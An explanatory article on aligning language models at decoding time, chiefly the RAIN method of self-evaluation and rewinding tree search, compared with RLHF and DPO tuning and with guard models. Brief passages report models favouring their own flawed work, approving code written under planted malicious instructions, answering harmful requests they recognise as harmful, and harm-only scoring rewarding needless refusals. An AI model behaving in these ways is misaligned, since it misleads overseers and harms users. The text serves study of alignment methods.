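# Aligning language models during decoding by self-evaluation and rewinding, compared with tuning

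## What aligning a model during decoding means

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which yields a base model that can plausibly continue almost any passage, including one leading to an insult or instructions for a crime. Alignment, in the practical sense, means getting such a model to respond the way people want. Developers usually do this with more training, which changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) and produces a tuned model. Decoding-time alignment leaves the weights unchanged and changes the procedure that turns predictions into text.

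The best-known example is *RAIN* (Rewindable Auto-regressive INference), by Li, Wei and colleagues (2023). A frozen model rates its own half-finished answers, and when a rating is poor, the system goes back and writes something else. On LLaMA 30B, a base model, the share of harmless answers to a set of sensitive questions rose from 82% to 97%, as judged by GPT-4. The open questions are how far such a procedure can replace tuning and what it adds to a model that has already been tuned.

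### One token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The decoding procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

$$P(y_{1:T}\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_{1:t-1})$$

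where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{1:t-1}$ the tokens before it and $T$ the length of the answer. The picking rule can vary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes that draw more or less adventurous. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens, top-p sampling the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. As Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, point out in their survey of decoding, greedy choices are only locally best, so a good answer that happens to open with an unlikely word may never appear. None of these rules checks whether the text is any good, and none goes back.

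That matters because every later token depends on the earlier ones, including the bad ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) give the example of GPT-4 wrongly answering that 9677 is not a prime number. GPT-4 then justified its answer with the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. Across three sets of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave their answer in the first token more than 95% of the time. When the researchers put the false justifications back to the models as fresh questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model cannot settle in a single step, so the error rates are not typical, and asking for reasoning before the answer removed most of the errors. Self-evaluation tries to use a model's ability to reject its own false statements when asked about them separately.

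Later work finds that errors also tend to follow errors in ordinary long answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that a factual claim by the smallest Qwen3 model tested was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. Asking a model for a better attempt while the bad passage remains in its context does not reliably help. When Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, left failed attempts in the context of 11 models, performance on reasoning tasks fell by 10–20%, and the new attempts repeated the structure of the old errors even where the model had correctly judged the old attempt wrong. This is a fair argument for deleting bad text outright, though Cheng and colleagues did not test rewinding.

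The pull is only a tendency. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that planted an error in a chain of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then made the model continue from there. The continuation corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45%. The error carried through in only 28%. A planted calculation error may be easier to correct or ignore than a harmful opening, because the rest of the working contradicts it.

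### Weights, prompts and decoding

Developers can shape a model's behaviour at three points, and most of their effort has gone into the weights. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a smaller set of good example answers, which makes similar answers more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the fine-tuned model. People compare pairs of its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to raise its answers' scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) described this three-step method for OpenAI's GPT-3. Labellers preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

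Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human comparisons with a model's. The method behind *Constitutional AI* (2022) produced a fairly harmless assistant this way, with no human labels for harm. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that in initial studies RLAIF matched or beat RLHF on benchmarks and cost much less. Of the training methods, RLAIF is the most similar to RAIN because both depend on a model judging text, but RLAIF turns the judgements into training data while RAIN uses them immediately, as it generates the answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a fourth training method, needs no separate reward model, and the formula below shows why.

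Prompting, the second point of intervention, places an instruction or a few worked examples ahead of the user's text. This changes what the model conditions on, but not its weights or the rule for picking each token. Prompts are easy to write and revise, but Wang and colleagues note that small changes in wording can produce large changes in performance.

The third point at which a model can be aligned is decoding. A scorer, which may be a reward model, a separate safety classifier or the language model itself under a special prompt, rates complete or partial answers, and the system uses the ratings to decide which text to keep. The language model needs no training run, but every answer requires extra computation. Methods that choose among samples are also limited to what the model generates, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats as a fundamental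 limitation.

### The goal that tuning and decoding share

RLHF does not simply maximise reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why that would go wrong: the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer and lose the variety and fluency of the original model. So the standard objective charges a price for moving away from the starting point:

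$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a complete answer. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that answer under the policy being sought, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the starting model. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers drawn from $\pi$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the same answers; it is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. The starting model is the base model in the simplest case, but in RLHF it is more often a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

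The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking, and the model has only three possible answers. Take $\beta=1$.

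| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison the dog | 0.50 | −1 | 0.184 | 0.18 |
| Decline to help | 0.30 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.29 |
| Talk to the owner | 0.20 | +1 | 0.544 | 0.53 |

The products sum to $Z=1.028$. The target scores 0.03 on the objective, compared with −0.30 for the unchanged model and −0.61 for always giving the best answer. Always giving the best answer scores lowest because the divergence penalty outweighs the extra reward. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 would raise the probability of the good answer to 0.80 and lower that of the poison answer to 0.04.

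Tuning adjusts the weights until the model's own probabilities come close to this target of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, after which a single draft per question is enough. The match is approximate because one set of weights must serve every prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) aims for the same target, but rearranges the solution to express the reward in terms of the two probabilities, $r=\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. When two answers to one prompt are compared, the $Z$ term is the same for both and cancels, so the language model can learn directly from preference pairs.

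A decoding method can leave the model's probabilities at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and still produce answers in the target proportions. The simplest way is rejection sampling. The system drafts an answer and always accepts it if it is the good one. It accepts a refusal with probability 0.37 and the poison with probability 0.14, and starts again whenever it rejects a draft. The accepted answers follow the target distribution exactly, and each takes about 2.6 drafts on average. Korbak and colleagues conclude more generally that fine-tuning and decoding are two ways of approximating the same distribution. Choosing the target is then separate from choosing the method, and a reward that favours poison would spoil the results of either method.

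The equivalence is useful in practice. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) sampled from the target for agents without access to their weights. With enough computation at test time, it outperformed a reinforcement learning baseline that had full access to the weights. However, it did train a small helper model to predict future reward, and it was tested on tasks such as online shopping, not on safety.

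Rejecting whole drafts soon becomes impractical with real answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of drafts needed can double with every step of the answer, even where the target at most doubles the probability of any one step. The paper's remedy starts with a value function, which estimates from a partial answer how good the finished one is likely to be. If the value function were perfect, the system could multiply each next token's probability by its value and sample from the target in one pass. Suppose the poison answer and the good answer both open with "You could". The average of exp(reward) over the two, weighted by how likely each is, comes to 1.04, against 1.00 for the refusal. The probability of the opening words therefore rises only from 0.70 to 0.71, and the choice between the good and poison answers comes later.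 Even a perfect value function may thus give little guidance at the start of an answer.

### Why frozen weights might be enough

The formula does not establish whether a base model can produce good answers in practice. Li and colleagues were confident that it can because of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had proposed a few months earlier in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Li and colleagues reasoned that if alignment only selects from what the model already has, it should not require new weights.

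In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 chosen examples, and people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. This shows how little data tuning may need, but it doesn't show that a model can do without tuning. The safety results were weaker. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

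Critics have since objected that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates it in terms of program length, so that a hard task counts as superficial for a model if a short program with access to the weights can do it well. By that measure, the results give the hypothesis reasonable support. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the base model Olmo3 32B to 72% on grade-school mathematics, while the base models tested scored between 3% and 30% unaided. But reaching a base model's best performance could take megabytes or even gigabytes, whereas about a kilobyte was enough after further training. Prompts, the only method tested that kept the weights frozen, gave modest gains at very small program sizes. These results give qualified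 support to RAIN's premise, because much of the capability is already present in a base model, but tuning makes it far easier to reach, and none of the tasks measured harmlessness.

### From best-of-N to rewinding

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a scorer. The system generates N complete answers, the scorer rates each, and the user gets the one with the highest rating. With N = 4 in the dog example, the system returns the good answer 59% of the time, the refusal 35% and the poison 6%. Raising N has a similar effect to lowering $\beta$. Because the scorer rates only complete answers, the system spends as much computation on a draft that went wrong in its third word as on a good one.

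Rewinding uses the scorer earlier. The model generates a chunk, a short run of tokens, and the scorer rates the answer so far. If the rating is good enough, the model keeps the chunk and continues. Otherwise, the system discards the chunk, returns to an earlier point and generates a different continuation, which no longer depends on the deleted words. In self-evaluation, the scorer is the writing model itself, prompted to judge whether the reply is harmful. RAIN adds a tree search that uses the scores of abandoned branches to choose the next ones. It has no explicit $\beta$ and is not claimed to sample from the target distribution, so the formula is more useful as a point of comparison than as a description of RAIN.

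Two related families of methods also work on a frozen model. Token reweighting, as Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, multiplies each candidate token's probability by $\exp(w\,r)$, where $r$ is the reward for the text up to and including that token and $w$ is a chosen strength. It does not go back to revise earlier tokens. Activation steering adds vectors to the model's internal activations before the model computes token probabilities. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) groups such methods with RAIN's search and notes that both often add computation to every answer.

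## How a model scores its own unfinished answer

RAIN has the model rate its own half-written answer. It copies the conversation into a separate prompt and asks the model a multiple-choice question about it.

### The question RAIN asks

The prompt that Li and colleagues use begins "Determine if the assistant's response is harmful" and tells the model to judge the conversation only by its content. Next come the user's question and as much of the answer as exists, followed by two options: A, the response is harmless, and B, it is harmful. If the model chooses "harmless", the text scores +1, and if it chooses "harmful", −1. The system then asks again with the two descriptions swapped, so that A now means harmful, and averages the results:

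$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}(s_1+s_2),\qquad s_1,s_2\in\{-1,+1\}$$

The options are swapped because some models favor one letter regardless of what it stands for. A model that always picks A scores +1 the first time and −1 the second, so its average is 0 and the bias does not push the search either way. A model that chooses by what the options say gets the same score both times, either +1 or −1.

Swapping the descriptions also cancels a preference for whichever option comes first, and such preferences can be large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed experiments in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film, with each pair shown in both orders. In the runs that recorded position, order alone decided a median of 40% of the items. GPT-3.5 chose the second text about nine times in ten in one run, and Llama 3.1 70B chose the first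 more than nine times in ten in another. When order decides the choice, averaging the two scores gives zero, which keeps the bias out of the result but does not supply the missing judgement. Averaging also does not correct a model's preference for the word "harmless", because that preference gives +1 in both orders.

For other goals, Li and colleagues change only the prompt. In the truthfulness prompt, they give the model a question and an answer, define as dishonest anything that contradicts objective facts or is subjective speculation, and ask whether the answer is truthful. This yes-or-no question has no lettered options to swap, so the method does not correct for any tendency to say yes. In the film review prompt, they ask whether the review is positive, explain that a review is positive if the reviewer likes the film, and add neutral as a third option.

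The human goal therefore enters through the prompt. Someone who wants different behaviour can rewrite a sentence or two, whereas RLHF would need new comparisons and another training run. RAIN's harm prompt does not cover whether a reply is useful, so a needless refusal can score as well as a helpful answer. With RAIN, a model asked how to crash a plane into the Willis Tower appropriately declined to answer, but the harm prompt would also give +1 to a model that declined to explain how to boil an egg.

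### How often the verdicts are right

Li and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with GPT-4's on HH (Helpful and Harmless), Anthropic's dataset of sensitive questions. The table shows how often the two agreed. Its last column converts each agreement rate into the chance that a candidate is harmless once the model has called it harmless, which is more useful for a search. That column assumes that the model errs equally often on harmful and harmless text and that 30% of candidates are harmful, so the chance before any verdict is 70%.

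| Model | Accuracy, with GPT-4 as reference | Chance of harmlessness after a "harmless" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 72% |
| LLaMA 13B | 60% | 78% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 91% |
| LLaMA 65B | 84% | 92% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 78% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 98% | 99% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For a model with accuracy $a$,

$$P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{verdict "harmless"})=\frac{0.7\,a}{0.7\,a+0.3\,(1-a)}$$

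Given 1,000 candidates, 700 harmless and 300 harmful, LLaMA 30B with its 81% accuracy would pass 567 harmless candidates and 57 harmful ones, so 91% of those it passes would be harmless. It would also reject 133 harmless candidates, over a third of everything it rejects. A model with 52% accuracy would pass 364 harmless candidates and 144 harmful ones, so 72% of those it passes would be harmless, barely better than the 70% without any verdict.

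This example assumes equal error rates, which real scorers may not have. A scorer that always answered "harmless" would be 70% accurate here but would leave the chance of harmlessness at 70%. Li and colleagues compare their figures with the 50% expected from random guessing, but they do not give the share of harmful texts in the test or say whether the texts were finished answers. If 82% of the test texts were harmless, as with LLaMA 30B's ordinary answers, always answering "harmless" would have scored slightly above the model's 81%.

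In a second, more direct check in the same paper, Li and colleagues generated 500 complete answers per question and had the model choose the best one. For LLaMA 7B, the share of harmless answers stayed at 64.4%, as expected if its judgements were close to random. For LLaMA 30B it rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so the larger model's judgements were better than chance. The rise is still smaller than the table might suggest. If 82% of candidates are harmless, and the model judges harmless and harmful answers with the same 81% accuracy and independent errors, about 95% of the answers it labels harmless should be harmless. One likely reason for the gap is that questions differ. When nearly every draft for a question is harmful, most of the drafts labelled harmless will be harmful too. Another is that a model may misjudge the same kind of answer every time, in which case extra drafts do not help.

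These are models from 2023, and larger, newer ones recognise harm well when asked directly. In a test in *SDGO* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct identified 100% of harmful requests but resisted only 21% when it simply answered them. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports something similar for harmful text that a user supplies as part of a harmless task. Asking for an explicit safety check first brought harmful responses below 5% on several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and from 100% to 28% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Prefix Probing* (2025) found a smaller gap between recognising and resisting, with models recognising the danger and still answering harmfully on only about 5% of harmful queries. The models shown there also included a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so the size of the gap evidently depends a lot on which requests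 the test contains.

All three results support the idea behind RAIN, that a model can recognize harmful text it would still write. But they concern requests or text from users, and rewinding requires the model to tell one answer from another. Every candidate answers the same request, so judging only the request would give them all the same score.

Evidence on answers is more mixed. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared a majority vote of large models with human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses in each language, and found about 94% agreement. That is a good result on a balanced sample, but it comes from a panel rather than a model judging its own work. The prompt also told the judges to count refusals and incoherent text as safe, which removes a mistake that small judges often make. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) found that judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters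 classed safe refusals as dangerous when the refusals acknowledged a risk. Their false positive rates were 24–50%, and using a 14-billion-parameter judge corrected the problem. A rewinding system that made this mistake would delete some of its safest candidates.

### Why a fragment is harder to judge

To illustrate their search, Li and colleagues suppose that the model has written "To rob a bank" and gives it −1. The next words could be "is a serious crime" or "you will need a getaway car", and nothing on the page yet decides between them. Two different quantities are in play here. One is the score the fragment would deserve if it were the whole answer. The other is its value, the average score of the finished answers that the model would go on to write:

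$$V(x,y_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1:T}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{1:t})}\big[r(x,y_{1:T})\big]$$

A search needs the value of an unfinished answer, which depends on the model writing it as well as the text so far. An opening that a tuned model usually turns into a warning can be low-risk from that model but high-risk from a base model that usually continues in the same direction.

The harm in a partial answer can differ from the harm in the finished one, even when the scorer works correctly. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) finds that prompted judges handle refusals well but overrate the harm in empty openings such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide". A high harm score is wrong if the answer ends there, because the opening contains no dangerous information, but if the model is still writing, a high score may better predict the harm in the finished answer.

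This leaves a choice about when to act. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes the tradeoff for guard models: a checker that acts on the opening may interrupt a legitimate educational answer, while one that waits until the harm is clear may let usable instructions through. The problem is milder for a rewinding system that holds back its text until checking is finished, because waiting wastes computation but shows the user no unchecked text.

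Reward models also have difficulty scoring fragments, because developers usually train them only on complete answers. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) generated many answers to one prompt and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score each full answer and, separately, its first third. They report "barely any correlation" between the two scores. Cutting the fragment at a natural break in the meaning improved the correlation slightly, but it remained very weak.

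Qiu and colleagues also followed a reward model's score through individual answers, sentence by sentence. In an explanation of statistical variance, the score fell by 6.13 at the sentence introducing "the following formula" and rose by 4.12 two steps later, when the answer began to explain the symbols. They attribute the drop to the formula's abrupt introduction. The score may also have fallen because the unfinished answer, read as if it were complete, ends at a colon. A search that discarded low-scoring answers at that point would have lost a good explanation.

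Other measurements are much more encouraging. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between a reward model's score for the first 100 tokens and its score for the whole answer. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), the correlation rose steadily as the text grew longer, on 50 prompts from the HH data. The 0.81 is somewhat inflated because some answers were shorter than 100 tokens and so had identical partial and full scores. It also covers five answers to each of many instructions, and some instructions probably get high scores whatever the model writes, which alone would produce a correlation. A search has to rank candidates for a single question. Qiu and colleagues examined this, but they plotted only one question. Neither result establishes how well a reward model can rank fragments in general.

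The performance of the search itself is better evidence. Qiu and colleagues ran their tree search with an ordinary reward model and compared it with plain best-of-N at equal computation. GPT-4 preferred the tree search's answers in 50.5–53% of comparisons, depending on the maximum length, with a margin of about three points, so ranking fragments this way gained almost nothing. The same search won up to 64% of comparisons when it used a score designed for partial text.

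### Scoring where the text is heading

That better score comes from a model tuned with DPO. The system adds up DPO's log-ratio of tuned to starting probabilities token by token while the answer is still growing:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_k\mid x,y_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{1:k-1})}=V^{*}(x,y_{1:t})-V^{*}(x)$$

Here $V^{*}$ is a version of the value that averages $\exp(r/\beta)$ over possible continuations, then takes $\beta$ times the logarithm. The sum therefore measures how much this value has risen since the prompt. In the barking dog example, with $\beta=1$, the running score is about 0.01 after the shared opening "You could" and ends at 0.97 for the good answer and −1.03 for the poison answer. Qiu and colleagues give early tokens more weight than later ones, and they warn that scores are comparable only between fragments of the same length. The method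 also requires a tuned model, so training is still needed even if the model writing the answer stays frozen.

A simpler remedy is to let the model continue, then score the longer text. RAIN does this as part of its search, which the next section describes. It scores "Robbing is" by averaging the scores of the continuations it has tried, such as "Robbing is illegal". *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a guard model, StreamGuard, to read a partial answer and predict how harmful its likely continuations are without generating them. The paper reports that StreamGuard intervened on time more often, and missed fewer unsafe responses, than a comparable guard trained to find the point where an answer turns unsafe.

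The system can also wait for a natural break before scoring. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences while the model writes the next ones, and it attributes unstable decisions and frequent false alarms to checking token by token. Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS), which Qiu and colleagues used for their test of natural breaks, ends a segment where the model becomes very uncertain about the next token, on the assumption that uncertainty peaks when one thought is over and several others could follow. Ending at a natural break makes a fragment readable but does not show how the answer will end, which may be why it helped so little in that test.

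The most thorough remedy is to train the scorer on partial text, so that it becomes a value function. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains a reward model on unfinished sequences so that its partial scores stay consistent with its full ones. The training treats longer fragments as more reliable because they contain more of the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tracks how such a scorer rates answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" as they are written. The score dips when the answer begins "It is" and jumps once "Rome" appears. Adding "GA", which turns the answer into a town in Georgia, lowers it again. Adding, correctly, that Rome is known as the Eternal City first lowers the score, which then partly recovers once no error has appeared. A search needs scores that move this way, following real changes in how good the answer is likely to be.

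### Guard models as an alternative

A separate guard model can judge the answer instead of the model writing it. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) summarises the usual trade-off: general models used as judges are flexible and can explain their verdicts but are sensitive to prompt wording, while dedicated guards are efficient. Self-evaluation needs no second model or labelled examples, but the model writing the answer must be capable enough to judge it, and the accuracy table shows how much this matters. A guard needs a policy, training data and memory of its own, but it can be small. The English version of *HaloGuard 2.0* has 0.8 billion parameters and scores answers as they are generated.

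The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that mainstream open guard models assess an answer only after it is complete. It introduces a separate streaming version that labels every token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that even a streaming guard cannot see the rest of the answer.

*HaloGuard 2.0* observes that in typical training collections nearly every harmful response is harmful from its first token, so a guard can do well on tests by judging the user's question and ignoring the answer. Such a guard might be adequate for blocking conversations, but it would be useless for rewinding because it could not distinguish between candidate answers to the same question.

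A separate guard model may make different mistakes from the model that writes the answer. When one model does both jobs, the same false belief can lead it to write an error and then approve it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that altering superficial cues, such as word choice, made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. Some bias remained because judges still agreed with the opinions they had expressed as writers. Removing it completely would require separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct.

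Some errors in an answer do not reflect a fixed belief, however. In one example from Li and colleagues, LLaMA-2-chat 13B wrote that the platypus has no backbone, but with RAIN it correctly answered that all mammals are vertebrates. GPT-4 likewise rejected most of its own false justifications, as described earlier. Self-evaluation is much more likely to catch mistakes that arise while writing than those the model would repeat when asked.

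*SafeLLM* (2025) combines the two kinds of scorer. It takes a weighted average of an external classifier's estimate of harm and the language model's own estimate, which comes from a two-option prompt much like RAIN's. Averaging helps most when the two scorers fail on different texts. A guard fine-tuned from the same model family as the language model may therefore add less, because it may make the same errors.

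### Whether models favour their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by other authors. This bias is less relevant to rewinding, because the same model writes every candidate. If the model raised all its scores by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Inflated scores do matter when the system accepts any text that scores above a threshold, as RAIN does when it ends a search early.

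*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides the closest evidence. In it, 12 models gave yes-or-no verdicts on requirements that a program could check. For each judge, the paper divides the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. On instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47 and were significantly above 1 for only two judges. On computer code, eight of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20.

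GPT-5's verdicts on code were nonetheless 97% accurate overall, but its errors were heavily concentrated on its own work. A plausible explanation is that a model that misreads a programming task when writing the code may misread it again when checking. Pombal and colleagues tried a majority vote of judges from five model families on the instruction-following tasks, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

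Models differ in whether they favour their own answers when comparing them with others. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave 20 models pairs of answers that two other models had rated about equal. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted the corresponding rate for pairs written entirely by others. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other answer and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against 42%. A self-evaluating system could therefore be too harsh or too lenient on its own answers, depending on the model.

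Part of the reported bias may be ordinary uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined four well-known studies using a baseline in which the judge's own answer was absent. Unsure judges make mistakes on those pairs too, and such mistakes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the reported results lost statistical significance. Żatuchin found no detectable preference for a model's own text in data from five older models, although all of them favored model-written text. Some preference is also deserved, since *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that models that write better answers tend to be better judges on tasks with checkable answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, measured how much more judges favored a model than human labels did, then subtracted the same measure for unrelated judges.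 Most pairs of related models still showed a positive bias.

In a self-evaluation prompt, where the text appears may matter more than who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same work in different positions in the conversation. When a code patch appeared in a new context as if the user had supplied it, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 (the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own patch in a follow-up turn, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it. Stating that the model had written the patch made little difference by itself. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch written under the influence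 of malicious instructions planted in the code. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

RAIN's prompt resembles the safer arrangement because it presents the conversation as a text to classify instead of asking the model to reconsider its last reply. Khullar and colleagues did not test RAIN, so the resemblance justifies only cautious optimism. The safer format also requires more computation, because the model must process the conversation again in a new context, whereas a follow-up question could reuse the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for text already processed.

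## How tree search and rewinding choose the next words

RAIN scores pieces of text from −1 to +1 with a self-evaluation prompt and uses the scores to build an answer in two nested loops. The inner loop tries possible continuations, scores them and returns to where it started. After enough tries, the outer loop permanently adds one chunk to the answer, and the inner loop starts again from the longer text. RAIN stops when the model produces the token that marks the end of an answer.

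The possible continuations form a tree. Its root is the user's question plus whatever part of the answer is already fixed. Below the root are several alternative next chunks, below each of those are chunks that could follow it, and so on, so any path downward spells out one possible continuation. For each chunk, Li and colleagues record the probability $p$ that the model gave it, the number of visits $n$ it has received, its value $v$, and an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning. The value is the average score of all the texts tried so far that pass through the chunk:

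$$v(Y)=\frac{1}{|S_Y|}\sum_{X\in S_Y}s(X)$$

Here $S_Y$ is the set of scored texts that begin with everything up to and including chunk $Y$, and $s(X)$ is the self-evaluation score of text $X$.

### One pass of the inner loop

Before the first pass, the model samples $q$ candidate chunks to follow the root. Each pass then has five steps.

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the system moves to the chunk with the highest selection score (defined below), then to the best of that chunk's own continuations, until it reaches a leaf, a chunk with nothing below it yet.
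2. **Score.** The model rates the whole text from the question to the leaf with the self-evaluation prompt.
3. **Update.** The system adds this score to the average of every chunk on the path and raises each of their visit counts by one. It may also adjust similar chunks that were not on the path.
4. **Expand.** The model samples $q$ new chunks that could follow the leaf, and the system attaches them to the tree with their probabilities.
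5. **Rewind.** The system returns to the root, keeping all the chunks and their records.

RAIN's search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method used by the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each simulation in MuZero into selection, expansion, evaluation and backup, which passes the new estimate to every node along the path. RAIN's steps are closely similar, except that it scores a leaf before expanding it. The larger difference is that MuZero evaluates a position with a network trained to predict how well it will turn out, whereas RAIN prompts the language model to classify the text written so far.

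In the full RAIN algorithm, the system returns to the root after every pass, whatever the score, although short accounts describe it as going back when a score is poor. A poor score lowers the averages along the path, which changes where the next pass goes. After a good score, the next pass will probably follow the same path and look one chunk further.

However, once the outer loop commits a chunk, the root moves forward and RAIN can no longer revise that chunk or anything before it. If an answer turns harmful further on than the search looked ahead, RAIN has to steer the rest of the answer away from harm while leaving the problematic opening in place.

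### The selection rule

The selection score balances two considerations, how well a chunk has done and how little the search has tried it:

$$\text{selection score}=v+c\cdot u,\qquad u=p\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

$N$ is the total number of visits to the chunk and its siblings, the other chunks that could stand in the same place. The constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration, and Li and colleagues use $c=2$ in all their experiments. The bonus $u$ is large for a chunk that has a high probability under the model but few visits relative to its siblings. It shrinks when the search visits the chunk and grows when the search visits a sibling.

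With $c=0$, the search would choose chunks by their average scores alone. An untried chunk starts at 0, halfway between harmful and harmless, so the search would keep returning to the first chunk that scored above 0 until its average fell back to 0, and it might never try a better sibling.

The rule is known as PUCT (predictor upper confidence bounds applied to trees). According to *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), Rosin introduced it in 2011 and Silver and colleagues refined it in 2017. Li and colleagues cite Rosin, but the formula they use is the later one. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explains the difference. The older family of rules comes from the mathematics of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, and adds a bonus proportional to

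$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{1+n}}$$

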